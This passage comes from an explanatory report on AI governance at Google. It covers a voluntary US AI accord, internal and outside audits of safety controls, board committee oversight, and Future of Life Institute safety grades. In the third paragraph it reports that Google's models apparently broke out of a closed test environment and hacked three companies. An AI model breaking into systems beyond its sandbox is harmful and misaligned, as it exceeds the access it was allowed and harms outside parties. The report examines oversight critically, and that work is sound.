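The second and fourth layers together resemble the internal audit function that Schuett proposed in 2023. If Google implements them, staff who check its safety controls will be able to contact independent directors directly. None of the internal councils is publicly known to have had such access. The fourth layer also overlaps with a request SHARE made in June, which Alphabet's board called unnecessary at the time.

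The third layer, outside audits, is also a change of direction. In April the board opposed an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation on the grounds that existing governance was sufficient. Five months later Pichai accepted outside audits of the company's safety controls. The two positions do not contradict each other, because they concern different subjects. The accord goes further than the outside tests of Gemini models, because an auditor of controls would also have to check whether Google acted on the results.

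Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. Google's models had reportedly hacked three companies during a test. An auditor could ask why the closed test environment failed and which manager was responsible for it.

The accord's effect depends on details it leaves open. Kumari notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Press accounts do not mention any requirement to publish the auditor's findings, or any power for the auditor or the committee to stop a release. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company deals with problems. A determined committee could read this as permission to hold a model back, while a passive one could accept a plan to fix the problem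 later.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its measures may eventually become law, but for now Google is free to dismiss its auditor, as it was to dissolve its external council in 2019.

Google does not appear to have named an auditor, an internal team or a board committee since the signing. The Risk and Compliance Committee is the obvious candidate because it consists of independent directors and already oversees AI risks. The AGI Futures Council would not qualify because managers sit on it. Google DeepMind published its long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon two weeks after the signing, but that was the company's report on its own model, not an external audit of its controls.

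### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade AI developers in six areas, including safety frameworks, information sharing, and governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind received a C overall. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second with a C+ each. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI as capable as people.

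The experts work from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A developer can therefore raise its grade by explaining its procedures better, even if the same people keep making the same decisions. It can also lose marks for safeguards it keeps confidential. The difference between a C and a C+ is too small to be much evidence of which company would be more likely to stop a dangerous launch.

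In July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the institute's ratings did not take all of its safety work into account, which is probably true of any rating by outsiders. The December grade is also partly out of date because it came before the April 2026 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, the change of leadership in August and the accord.
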